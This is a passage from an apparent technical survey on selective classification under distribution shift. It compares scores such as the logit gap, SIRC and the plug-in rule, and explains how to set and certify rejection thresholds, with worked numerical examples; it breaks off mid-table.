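B is the safer input by this score, since its gap is 2.5 and A's is 2. As the scale grows, softmax confidence approaches the same ranking. A variant that first divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector did about as well.

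On EVA, the gap was clearly better than softmax confidence. The table gives AURC in percent for ImageNet photographs alone and with other images added.

| Test images | Logit gap | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| With unknown classes | 11.7 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| With unknown classes, coverage up to 10% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| With damaged images and unknown classes | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

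For a user who accepts only the safest tenth of inputs, the gap therefore avoided unknown objects as well as a distance score did, without any stored features. It did not improve on softmax confidence for either the camera-trap photos or the Amazon reviews, where its AURC was 14.2% against 14.0% for softmax confidence.

Another repair divides the largest logit by a norm of the logits, which measures their overall size. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) reports that this score gave a ResNet-50 higher coverage than softmax confidence under every shift tested, with the target accuracy set to the model's original ImageNet accuracy. Both repairs use values that the classifier already computes.

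### SIRC: softmax confidence with a correction for unfamiliar inputs

If a classifier will meet both difficult known objects and unknown ones, a user may want to combine two scores. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC (softmax information retaining combination) to leave softmax confidence almost unchanged on familiar inputs. Let p be the softmax confidence and o an OOD score computed from the features, such as the part outside the main directions that ViM uses. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of o on ID data. With their recommended settings, the combined incompetence score is:

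s = (1 − p) × [1 + exp((o − m)/σ − 3)]

For an input of average familiarity, the factor in square brackets is 1.05, so softmax confidence determines the ranking. The factor rises to 2 when the OOD score is three standard deviations above the mean, and to 21 at six. An image with 98% confidence and an OOD score six standard deviations above the mean therefore gets 0.02 × 21 = 0.42, the same score as an image of average familiarity with 60% confidence.

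In their tests, this lowered failure AUROC on ID images by less than 0.2 points. The average AUROC for separating unknown-class images from correctly classified ID images rose from 91.0% to 92.6% over nine collections. Most of the gain came from collections that looked very different from ImageNet. On random noise, this AUROC rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, but on classes similar to the known ones it stayed at about 85.5%.

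SIRC also works fairly well when the OOD score is bad. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual score alone had an AUROC of 38%, worse than guessing, but SIRC reached 95.5%, close to the 95.8% for softmax confidence. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, wrongly accepted 45% of these frames, compared with 14% for energy alone.

No single OOD score helped on every dataset. *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) therefore extended the method to use several OOD scores at once, which made the gains more consistent.

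Because the formula is a product, the score is zero whenever p is exactly 1 or rounds to 1, however unfamiliar the image is. When Liang and colleagues added unknown classes to ImageNet, SIRC did worse than softmax confidence on EVA, with an AURC of 13.7% against 12.6%, although they fitted SIRC on only a small sample.

### The plug-in rule

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best way to combine the two kinds of evidence when OOD inputs come from unknown classes. Let e(x) be the probability that the best available label for an ID input x is wrong. Let p_id(x) and p_ood(x) be the densities of x in the ID and OOD data. The user pays:

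- c_in for rejecting an ID input
- c_out for accepting an OOD input
- 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting an ID input with a wrong label

Weighted by how common the input is, the two options at x cost:

accept: (1 − c_in − c_out) × p_id(x) × e(x) + c_out × p_ood(x)

reject: c_in × p_id(x)

The total cost is lowest when the rule takes the cheaper option at every input. Dividing both lines by p_id(x) shows that it should reject x when:

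(1 − c_in − c_out) × e(x) + c_out × p_ood(x)/p_id(x) > c_in

A classifier should always reject an input that never occurs in ID data. The rejection rule reduces to Chow's rule when c_out = 0, since only the error probability matters, and to the ideal OOD detector when c_in + c_out = 1, since only the density ratio matters. Between these extremes, the rule is a confidence threshold that becomes stricter as the input becomes more typical of OOD data.

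Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.2, so that the weight on ID errors is 0.7.

| Input | e(x) | p_ood/p_id | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.055 | Accept |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | Reject |
| Clear but unfamiliar | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Reject |
| Slightly doubtful on both counts | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.11 | Reject |

The rule adds the two kinds of evidence, whereas SIRC multiplies them. SIRC would give the third input the lowest possible score, because that input's confidence is 1. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general, even though it often works.

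In practice, e(x) and the density ratio are unknown, so the plug-in rule replaces them with estimates, such as one minus softmax confidence for e(x) and a transformed OOD score for the ratio. An OOD score computed from ID data alone contains no information about p_ood, so it can be a poor estimate of the ratio. The user sets the relative penalty for accepting an OOD input and the share of inputs to reject, then tunes the one remaining number until the rule rejects that share.

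The plug-in rule's results varied with the quality of the OOD score it used. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 on equal numbers of ImageNet photographs and images from unknown classes, and weighted an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as an in-distribution error. With the residual as the OOD score, the plug-in rule beat SIRC on five of eight OOD collections. On photographs of faces, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.145 with the plug-in rule, 0.178 with SIRC and 0.241 with softmax confidence. On textures, the plug-in rule did worst, with 0.252 against 0.219 and 0.220 for the other two.

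The rule is unsuitable under covariate shift because its derivation penalizes every accepted OOD input, even though the classifier may label many of them correctly.

### Double scoring with two thresholds

A simpler option is to keep both scores and give each its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, by Li and colleagues (not the group behind the 2025 paper), calls this double scoring. The rule accepts an input only if its OOD score and its incompetence score are both at or below their thresholds. The user can therefore combine ViM with softmax confidence, for example, without putting them on a common scale.

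The method comes with two measures. DS-F1 starts from precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified ID inputs, and recall, the share of all ID inputs that the rule accepts and the classifier labels correctly:

DS-F1 = the highest value of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) over all pairs of thresholds

Suppose there are 100 ID and 50 OOD inputs. One pair of thresholds accepts 80 ID inputs, 76 of them correctly labelled, and 10 OOD inputs. Precision is 76/90, recall is 76/100 and F1 is 0.80. DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds, so it is at least 0.80. If the classifier mislabels any ID input, DS-F1 stays below 1 even with perfect scores, because rejecting that input doesn't raise recall.

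DS-AURC adapts the area under the risk-coverage curve. Its coverage is the share of ID inputs accepted, and its risk is the share of accepted inputs that are either misclassified ID inputs or OOD inputs. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage with different risks, so DS-AURC takes the lowest risk in each narrow band of coverage and averages over the bands.

Under both measures, using two scores can't give worse results than using either one alone, because a user can always set one threshold to reject nothing. This guarantee assumes the thresholds are the best ones for the test data, and finding those requires labels. Without those labels, a user may well get worse results with two scores than with one.

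On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding an OOD score to softmax confidence helped noticeably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones, much as SIRC did. Using a separate threshold for each score also means accepting inputs that are slightly doubtful on both. In the plug-in example, the rule rejects an input with no OOD evidence when e(x) exceeds 0.14, and an input with no risk of an ID error when the ratio exceeds 0.5. A double-scoring rule with those two limits would accept the fourth input, which the plug-in rule rejects.

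### Scores that use examples of errors

Heng and Soh add to confidence a measure of how closely an input resembles past errors, whereas the combinations so far add a measure of how unfamiliar it is. Besides Δ-KNN, they tested Δ-Mahalanobis, which compares an input's Mahalanobis distances to correctly classified and misclassified examples. Either score can be added to the logit gap, with a weight that keeps one from dominating the other. The table gives AURC in percent for mixes of familiar and covariate-shifted inputs, averaged over seven image sets for CLIP and four for EVA.

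| Score | CLIP | EVA | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.4 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| SIRC | 14.8 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.3 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 9.8 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| Logit gap | 5.7 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Δ-Mahalanobis | 6.5 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Δ-Mahalanobis + logit gap | 5.1 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| Δ-KNN + logit gap | 5.0 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

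Using the classifier's errors gives the biggest improvement over an ordinary distance score. On the reviews, for example, AURC fell from 21.3% with nearest-neighbour distance to 14.2% with Δ-KNN. Yet the logit gap, which needs no examples, did slightly better on average than both Δ scores in all three tests. Adding a Δ score to the logit gap lowered AURC by at most another 0.7 points. SIRC did badly on CLIP, but it was designed for OOD inputs that come from unknown classes, and these tests contain none.

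Δ-KNN needs less labelled data than Δ-Mahalanobis. With 1% of the labelled ImageNet images, the combination with Δ-KNN still beat the logit gap on ordinary photographs, while the combination with Δ-Mahalanobis had an AURC of 10.5%, because Δ-Mahalanobis must estimate means for every class. With 0.1% of the images, about one per class, the Δ-KNN combination only matched the logit gap.

### Estimating competence directly

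Some methods try to estimate the probability of a correct answer instead of only ranking inputs. *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) introduced ALICE, which estimates competence, defined as the probability that the classifier's error on an input stays below a limit chosen by the user. Pohland and Tomlin (2024) developed PaRCE, which measures how familiar an image is by how well a second network can reconstruct it.

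Both methods build on a simple decomposition:

P(correct) = P(ID) × P(correct if ID) + P(OOD) × P(correct if OOD)

They estimate the probability that an input is ID and classified correctly, but leave out the probability that it is OOD and classified correctly, so the result is a lower bound on the probability of a correct prediction. If an image has a 50% chance of being ID and the classifier is right on 90% of such ID inputs, the estimate is 45%. This is exact when OOD inputs come from unknown classes, because the classifier can't label them correctly. Under covariate shift, the estimate can be much too low. If the classifier is also right on 80% of such OOD inputs, the true probability in this example is 85%.

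In the papers that introduced them, ALICE predicted competence better than softmax confidence on digits and small photographs, and PaRCE was the best of several methods at separating correctly classified, misclassified and OOD images. Neither method was in FD-Shifts or Heng and Soh's comparison, so it is unclear how they compare with the logit gap.

### Training a selector on known OOD data

A developer who has some OOD data can train a separate model, called a selector, to predict errors. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) did this for question answering in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained the selector on questions from the original source and one other, labeled by whether the system had answered them correctly, and tested it on a mix that included a source it had never seen. Training on errors from one new domain helped the selector predict errors in another. At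 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions, compared with 48% when it relied on softmax probabilities.

Training on OOD images doesn't always help with unknown classes. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a version of their plug-in rule on a mixture of in-distribution and unlabelled OOD images. When the OOD images came from the collection used in the test, the risk on photographs of places fell to 0.199, from 0.324 for the version with the residual and no OOD training. When they were random internet images, the risk on house numbers was 0.289, much worse than the 0.205 of the version without OOD training.

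Li and colleagues found the same problem when they added an "unknown" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines. They trained it with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns, and it then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on OOD images, and the classifier's accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. A separate selector avoids that loss because it doesn't change the classifier.

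### Which score to use

The choice depends mainly on the expected kind of failure and on the data at hand.

| Expected inputs | Data available | Reasonable choice | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, new appearance | None | Softmax confidence or logit gap | None |
| Known classes, new appearance | Labelled examples, including errors | Δ-KNN + logit gap | Stored features and a search |
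| Unknown classes that look very different | ID images | SIRC, or the plug-in rule if the costs are known | One projection per image |
| Unknown classes that resemble known ones | ID images | Softmax confidence or logit gap | None |
| A shift similar to one seen before | Labelled OOD examples | Trained selector | Training a second model |

Softmax confidence and the logit gap are the natural scores to try first, because a user can compute both from stored logits and compare them on a few hundred labelled inputs. Using a nearest-neighbour distance alone is harder to justify unless such a comparison shows that it predicts errors better on the user's own network.

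Whether to combine scores depends on the size of the gain. In Heng and Soh's test, the best combination lowered AURC for 10,000 reviews from 13.9% to 13.6%. If the gain were the same at every coverage, this would mean roughly 15 fewer errors among the 5,000 reviews accepted at 50% coverage, which may not justify storing and maintaining a set of labelled examples. On CLIP, by the same estimate, switching from softmax confidence to the logit gap would prevent about 140 errors, and it takes only one subtraction per image.

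## Setting the rejection threshold

An out-of-distribution score ranks inputs, but the user still has to choose the threshold α above which to reject them. The table lists four ways to choose α.

| Method | Data needed | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The cost of an error and of a rejection, plus labelled inputs like those in use | The lowest expected cost |
| ID percentile | Unlabelled ID inputs | A known coverage on ID data |
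| Accuracy target | Labelled ID inputs | An error probability below a limit at every accepted score, on ID data |
| Certified limit | Labelled inputs like those in use | A limit on the error rate that holds with a stated confidence |

### Weighing errors against rejections

Chow's rule gives the best threshold when the user can say how bad an error is compared with a rejection. It works for any two costs, not only for an error cost of 1. If an error costs C_e and a rejection C_r, accepting x has an expected cost of r(x) × C_e, where r(x) is the error probability. The user should therefore accept x when:

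r(x) ≤ C_r / C_e

If a wrong diagnosis is as bad as 50 unnecessary second readings, the limit on the classifier's chance of error is 1/50, or 2%, and scans above it are rejected. The second reader can also make mistakes. If they misread 3% of the rejected scans, a rejection is on average as bad as 1 + 0.03 × 50 = 2.5 unnecessary second readings, and the limit rises to 5%.

This limit applies to each input separately. Most accepted inputs will have an error probability well under 5%, so their overall error rate will be lower than 5%. A user who kept accepting inputs until the overall error rate reached 5% would accept some whose error probability is above the limit.

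Networks are often overconfident, so using one minus softmax confidence as r(x) can underestimate the error rate. On 1,000 held-out images, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Gogulapati tested had an average confidence of 98.1%, which implies an error rate of 1.9%, but its actual error rate was 7.6%.

A safer method is to try every threshold on labelled inputs and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. In the earlier ten-input example, the classifier's results in order of score were 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.3 for a rejection, accepting the first five inputs gives a total of 1.5 and accepting the first seven gives 1.9, so accepting five is better. If the penalty for a rejection is 0.6, the totals are 3.0 and 2.8, so accepting seven is better. The labelled inputs must resemble the ones the classifier will receive.

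Many users can't assign numerical costs to errors and rejections. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where the costs of a handover and an error are both hard to specify. The cost of a rejection can also vary between inputs, which the general formulation in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for. For example, a handover in the middle of a bend is worse than one on an empty road.

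### A fixed percentile of ID scores

A percentile threshold can be set without labels or a judgment of how much worse an error is than a rejection. The user scores ID images that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the score, then sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. With 1,000 images, this is the 950th lowest score. The rule will then accept about 95% of future ID images, usually to within 1.4 percentage points. With 100 images, the margin is about 4 points.

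Setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID images does not determine the classifier's accuracy on them. A random score can meet the same target, but the classifier will on average be equally accurate on accepted and rejected images. The choice of percentile limits even a perfect score. If the classifier mislabels 10% of ID images, rejecting 5% leaves at least half of the errors in place. If it mislabels only 1%, at least four out of five rejected images had the right label.

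In a new domain, the percentile doesn't determine coverage either. On SVIRO, a dataset of computer-generated car seat images, Müller and colleagues found a median coverage of 28% with Deep-KNN, and 90% of the results lay between 5% and 64%. Accuracy on accepted inputs can also be far below ID accuracy. With softmax confidence on the camera-trap photos of TerraIncognita, the median was 38 points lower.

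The 95th percentile is an arbitrary choice. Müller and colleagues also tried nearby percentiles, which made little difference to how the scores compared. A user who wants fewer errors can choose a lower percentile, but cannot tell how much lower it should be without labels.

### A target for accuracy

With labelled ID images, the user can learn how the error rate depends on the score and set the threshold accordingly. Müller and colleagues tried this as well:

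1. On labelled ID images, fit a function that takes the score and returns the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong.
2. Require this function never to fall as the score rises.
3. Accept an input if its estimated error probability is at most 1 − A_ID, the classifier's error rate on all ID images.

The function never falls as the score rises, so it keeps the inputs in the same order and only serves to find a threshold on the original score. An image that scores higher than any ID image also gets an error probability at least as high as theirs.

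The aim was to keep accuracy in the new domain at or above ID accuracy. On ID data, accepting every image already achieves this. The rule is stricter, as it rejects any input whose own error probability is above the average. This leaves a margin for the distribution shift. The following example divides ID images into four equal groups by score.

| Scores | Error rate | Share of ID images | Share of new images |
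|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| Second lowest | 3% | 25% | 10% |
| Second highest | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| Highest | 30% | 25% | 60% |

The overall ID error rate is 10%, so the rule accepts every group except the highest-scoring one. This lowers the error rate on accepted ID images to 3.3%. The new domain has many more high-scoring images, and accepting all images from this domain would give an error rate of 20%. The rule accepts 40% of the domain's images, with an error rate of 4.6%.

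The new error rate would also stay below 10% with any other mix of scores, because every accepted group has an error rate below 10%. The rule doesn't protect against a rise in the error rates within the groups. If those rates doubled in the new domain, the error rate on accepted images would be 9.3%, which is still within the target. If they tripled, it would be 13.9%.

With ViM, accuracy on the accepted images was at least as high as ID accuracy in most cases, but coverage was low. Maximum logit gave higher coverage, but accuracy often fell below ID accuracy, for example on TerraIncognita. Even ViM failed in some domains, and Müller and colleagues call the approach tentative.

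They conclude that the logits alone don't contain enough information to set such a threshold. The result suggests that a given maximum logit meant a higher error rate in the new domains than on ID data. A stricter threshold might also have kept accuracy at the ID level, but a user with only ID data couldn't have known how strict to make it.

The fit is also difficult for a very accurate classifier. If the classifier gets 99.8% of ID images right, the user must find the score at which the error probability reaches 0.2%, but 1,000 labelled images will contain only about two errors.

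### A certified limit on the error rate

An error rate measured on a small sample may be low by luck. If 40 labelled images pass the threshold and the classifier labels them all correctly, its true error rate on accepted images could still be 5%, since a classifier with that error rate would get all 40 right 13% of the time. A certificate accounts for this by giving an upper limit on the error rate together with a confidence level, such as 95%.

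The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose a threshold accepts n labelled examples, k of them with wrong answers. The bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

sum over i from 0 to k of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = δ

If U is at or below the target, the user can certify the threshold. The confidence refers to the draw of the labelled sample. If many users follow this procedure, each with their own sample, at most 5% will certify a threshold whose true error rate is above the target.

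When there are no errors (k = 0), only one term of the sum remains and the formula becomes (1 − U)^n = δ. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the user then needs:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The user needs 59 accepted examples if none is misclassified, 93 if one is, and 124 if two are. These totals include only accepted examples, so a threshold that accepts half of the inputs requires twice as many labelled inputs.

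The count of 59 is valid only if the user chose a single threshold before looking at the labels. A user who tries 315 rules and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that passed by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of rules. With δ = 0.05/315, the formula gives 170.6, so the user needs 171 accepted examples without an error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to test fewer thresholds. Their method sorts the labelled examples by score, computes the bound for a threshold in the middle, and moves to a looser threshold if the bound is below the target or to a stricter one if it isn't. With 5,000 labelled examples, the search takes 13 steps, so the method divides δ by 13. To meet a 5% target at 95% confidence, a threshold would then have to accept at least 109 examples, even if the classifier got all of them right. One weakness is that the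 proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the labels to choose it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 labelled images, a target error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%. The rule accepted 79% of separate test images, with an error rate of 0.92%. However, its error guarantee looks weaker than they report. The rule accepted about 3,900 of the labelled images, of which the classifier misclassified about 31. For these counts, the formula with δ = 0.001/13 gives a bound of about 1.5%, compared with the reported 0.99%.

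Another way to avoid the correction is to test thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ however many thresholds follow it. But one unlucky failure ends the search. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the strictest threshold failed and the system rejected everything, although looser thresholds would have passed. A strict threshold may accept too few examples to pass, so the order should begin with one that accepts at least 59 (for a 5% target).

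### What a certificate costs in labels and coverage

Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard*, published in November 2026, shows how much coverage a user can certify with a small labelled sample. It compares five scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier: softmax confidence, entropy (which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities spread over the classes), the distance to the average features of the predicted class, and two combinations of these. The Bonferroni correction covered all 315 rules (5 scores × 21 candidate thresholds × 3 sample sizes). The table gives the share of test images accepted with a certified error rate of at most 5%.

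| Score | 250 labelled images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Distance | Not certified | Not certified | 61.96% |
| Softmax and entropy | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
| All three signals | Not certified | 67.67% | 80.61% |

The user needs at least 171 accepted images with no errors among them, so the threshold must accept more than two thirds of a 250-image sample. At 70% coverage on the test set, the error rate was 2.24% with distance and 0.61% with entropy, which correspond to about four errors and one error in 175 accepted images. A score that ranks errors badly lets through more errors at the same coverage, and each error raises the number of labels the user needs.

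The certified rules had much lower error rates than required. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy rule accepted 846 and made 15 errors on them, a rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on the error rate for these counts is 4.0%, and the rate on the test images was 2.05%. Part of this margin comes from correcting for 315 rules, and a user who needs only one score and one sample size could test far fewer. The candidate thresholds were also widely spaced, so the next looser one may have been well over the limit.

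These results come from one training run on one dataset. *ShiftGuard* does not test on shifted data, so its results don't show whether distance would be more useful there.

The number of labels needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the target. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accepted examples a user needs for an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate. For a target of 10% at 95% confidence, the user needs 179 if the true error rate is 5%. But a single certificate covers only the average, and a rule with a 4% error rate overall may have a 15% error rate for a small group of patients. Obtaining separate certificates for 50 groups takes 450 examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 per group if it is 9%.

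### Why certificates lapse under shift

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the labelled examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a threshold accepts both clear scans, 1% of which the classifier gets wrong, and slightly blurred ones, 20% of which it gets wrong. At the hospital that supplied the labelled examples, 90% of the accepted scans are clear, so the error rate is 2.9%, and with a large enough sample the bound will be below 5%. At a new hospital, only half of the accepted scans are clear, so the error rate is 10.5%, although the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of scan. The error rate would also rise if the mix stayed the same but the new hospital's scanner made blurred scans harder to read.

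In an appendix, Jaeger and colleagues tested when such a guarantee holds. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 along with ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. They then used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to choose thresholds for an error rate of at most 15%, with several values of δ. On ordinary test images, the error rate exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. On images with noise, blur and other damage, the guarantees failed as the damage got worse, and those with the lowest confidence level failed first.

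A smaller δ therefore gave some protection against shift, but only as a side effect. It makes the threshold stricter to allow for sampling error in the labelled data, and that allowance shrinks as the sample grows. With 100,000 labelled images, the same δ would leave almost no margin. Jaeger and colleagues suggest running this kind of test on plausible shifts to see roughly how far the error rate might exceed the target.

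Saeed and colleagues ran a similar test on language models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort customer messages by topic. They certified thresholds at a target error rate of 10%, then counted how often the true rate exceeded this target in nine shifted settings, with three training runs each. When the threshold was on the largest probability, a small model exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests, and its average error rate on accepted inputs was 16%. A larger model exceeded the target in 5 tests.

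A score trained to predict errors, which also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options, reduced these counts to 5 and 3. Saeed and colleagues suspect that the largest probability means something different with 4 options than with 77. At a 5% target, the method that certified thresholds on ID data alone could rarely certify any threshold and rejected nearly everything, which is the only reason it almost never exceeded the limit in the tests.

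The safest rule in Saeed and colleagues' comparison applied the stricter of two thresholds to every input. They certified one threshold on ID data and the other on stand-in domains, two tasks that differed from both the training and the test data. With this rule, the small model exceeded the 10% target in 3 of 27 tests and the larger one in 2. The rule lowered the larger model's coverage by about 7 points. They found it while analysing their results, so it still needs a test on fresh data. It doesn't provide a guarantee for a new domain, but anyone with data from several hospitals or drawing styles could try it.

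### Reweighting the labelled sample

If only the mix of inputs changes, reweighting the labelled ID examples can correct the estimated error rate without labels from the new domain. Each example gets a weight equal to the density ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the same ratio that an ideal OOD score uses. The estimated error rate is the total weight of the accepted examples that are misclassified, divided by the total weight of all accepted examples.

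In the hospital example, the share of clear scans among accepted ones falls from 90% to 50%, so each clear scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The share of blurred scans rises from 10% to 50%, so their weight is 5. A labelled sample with 900 clear scans and 9 errors, and 100 blurred scans and 20 errors, gives:

(9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5) / (900 × 0.56 + 100 × 5) = 105/1,000 = 10.5%

This is the true error rate at the new hospital, and the user can now look for a stricter threshold. But the estimate depends mostly on 100 blurred scans. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 360, so the 1,000 labelled scans give an estimate about as precise as 360 scans from the new hospital would. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that training with such weights is also unstable on small samples, though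 it works well on large ones.

Reweighting makes three demands on the data:

- An input must have the same probability of each label in both domains. This rules out unknown classes, as well as a new hospital that defines a disease differently.
- Every kind of input in the new domain must also occur in the ID data, and not too rarely. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), for example, proves its guarantee for shifted data on the assumption that the density ratio is known and has an upper limit.
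- The user must know the ratio or estimate it from unlabelled inputs from the new domain, so reweighting isn't possible on the first day.

One way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from ID inputs, a method that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) analyses. With equal numbers of both, an input to which this classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The method fails when the style changes a lot, as from photos to cartoons. A network can easily tell the two apart, so nearly every photo gets a weight close to zero, and there are no labelled cartoons to receive the remaining weight.

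Errors in the estimated ratios can also invalidate the certificate. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates that limit the error rate and require a minimum coverage in the new domain. In 1,024 simulated settings, its method issued 583 certificates when it had the exact ratios, but only 8 when it had to estimate them and allow for the uncertainty. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler plug-in method without a formal guarantee violated its limits in 662 settings. On real data, where the labelled questions were about Wikipedia articles and the new ones about news articles, the method that allowed for uncertainty issued no certificate.

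Priye and colleagues compared a shift that reweighting can correct with one that it can't. They used a classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant by intent, with a target accuracy of 90% on accepted requests. When requests that fit none of the known intents rose to 30% of the total, accuracy under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact class frequencies raised it to 93.5%, at a coverage of 45.5%. In another test, they changed the correct labels for some requests but not the requests themselves. All density ratios were 1, so reweighting changed nothing, and only new labels helped. Recalibrating on new labels restored accuracy to 91.3% at 5% severity but roughly halved coverage, and at 10% severity it led to every request being rejected.

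### Moving a certified threshold to new conditions

The most detailed test of whether a certified threshold still works elsewhere is in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026). The paper studthe networks that detect cars in point clouds from LiDAR, a laser sensor used on automated vehicles. Each detection is a box around a supposed car. The system rejects a detection if four separately trained networks place the box in positions that differ too much, or if their confidence that a car is there is too low. The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames (single scans by the sensor).

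Patel and Jung certified a threshold in one condition, used it unchanged in another, and computed a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. They counted the target as still met if the whole interval was below the limit, as failed if the whole interval was above it, and as undecided if the interval included the limit. They moved thresholds between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained networks.

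One threshold set on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five random divisions of the data at a limit of 1%. Some changes in distance also caused failures at that limit, but not in every division. At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds set on near objects usually failed on far ones, and thresholds set in clear weather usually failed in rain, for at least one of the two scores. The reverse moves were safe at that limit. Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a move accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the system would have withheld most of the real cars it had found.

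A score can still rank errors well when its threshold no longer works. In rain, the failure AUROC of the confidence-based score rose from 84.4% to 85.6%, and the threshold rejected nearly the same shares of right and wrong detections as in clear weather. But wrong detections were more common in rain (42% of the total, compared with 33% in clear weather) and were spread differently over the frames. The average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. For the disagreement score, failure AUROC rose from 74.9% to 90.5% after the move from nuScenes to KITTI. But the scores were lower overall on KITTI, so the old threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

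All these results treat each frame as an independent example, which Patel and Jung warn isn't justified. Frames from one recording show the same cars on the same road, often half a second apart. If we count whole recordings instead, the same formula that gives 59 for a 5% limit gives a minimum of 299 error-free recordings to choose a threshold for a 1% limit, and 368 to test it in the new condition. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, so the data could not show for any move whether a threshold met the 1% limit. Similarly, a hospital that labels ten scans from each of 100 patients has closer to 100 independent examples than 1,000.

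The most reliable way to get a valid certificate in a new domain is to label a random sample of inputs from that domain. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) takes this approach for power grids, where a fast model decides which possible equipment failures need a full simulation. It avoids reweighting because the density ratio is unknown after a change in how the grid operates. Checking one preset threshold only requires labels for inputs that the threshold accepts. A new hospital could take the threshold from the old one and have an expert label a random sample of accepted scans, each from a different patient. If the classifier is right on the first 59, the hospital can certify an error rate of at most 5% on the scans it accepts, as long as the distribution of its scans doesn't change.

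## How rejection fails on shifted data, and how to notice

A threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another even if the classifier and the score stay the same. The table shows three ways this can happen, using 100 scans grouped into three bands by score. The user accepts the lowest two bands and rejects the highest one. Each cell gives the number of wrong answers and the number of scans in the band.

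| Situation | Lowest scores | Middle scores | Highest scores | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 97.5% |
| Errors get low scores | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 5 of 20 | 80% | 75% |
| Correct predictions get high scores | 0 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 70 | 30% | 96.7% |
| The same score means more errors | 0 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 85% |

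When errors get low scores, a quarter of the answers are wrong in every band, so none of the thresholds raises accuracy. When correct predictions get high scores, the accepted answers are almost as reliable as before, but coverage drops so far that a person has to read 70 scans instead of 20. In the last row, the score still ranks errors well, but the old threshold now gives 85% accuracy. Accepting only the lowest band would raise accuracy to 100% but halve coverage.

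Uneven effects across groups don't show up in these totals at all. Suppose that 80 of the old hospital's 100 scans are from adults and 20 are from children:

| Group | Accuracy on all scans | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
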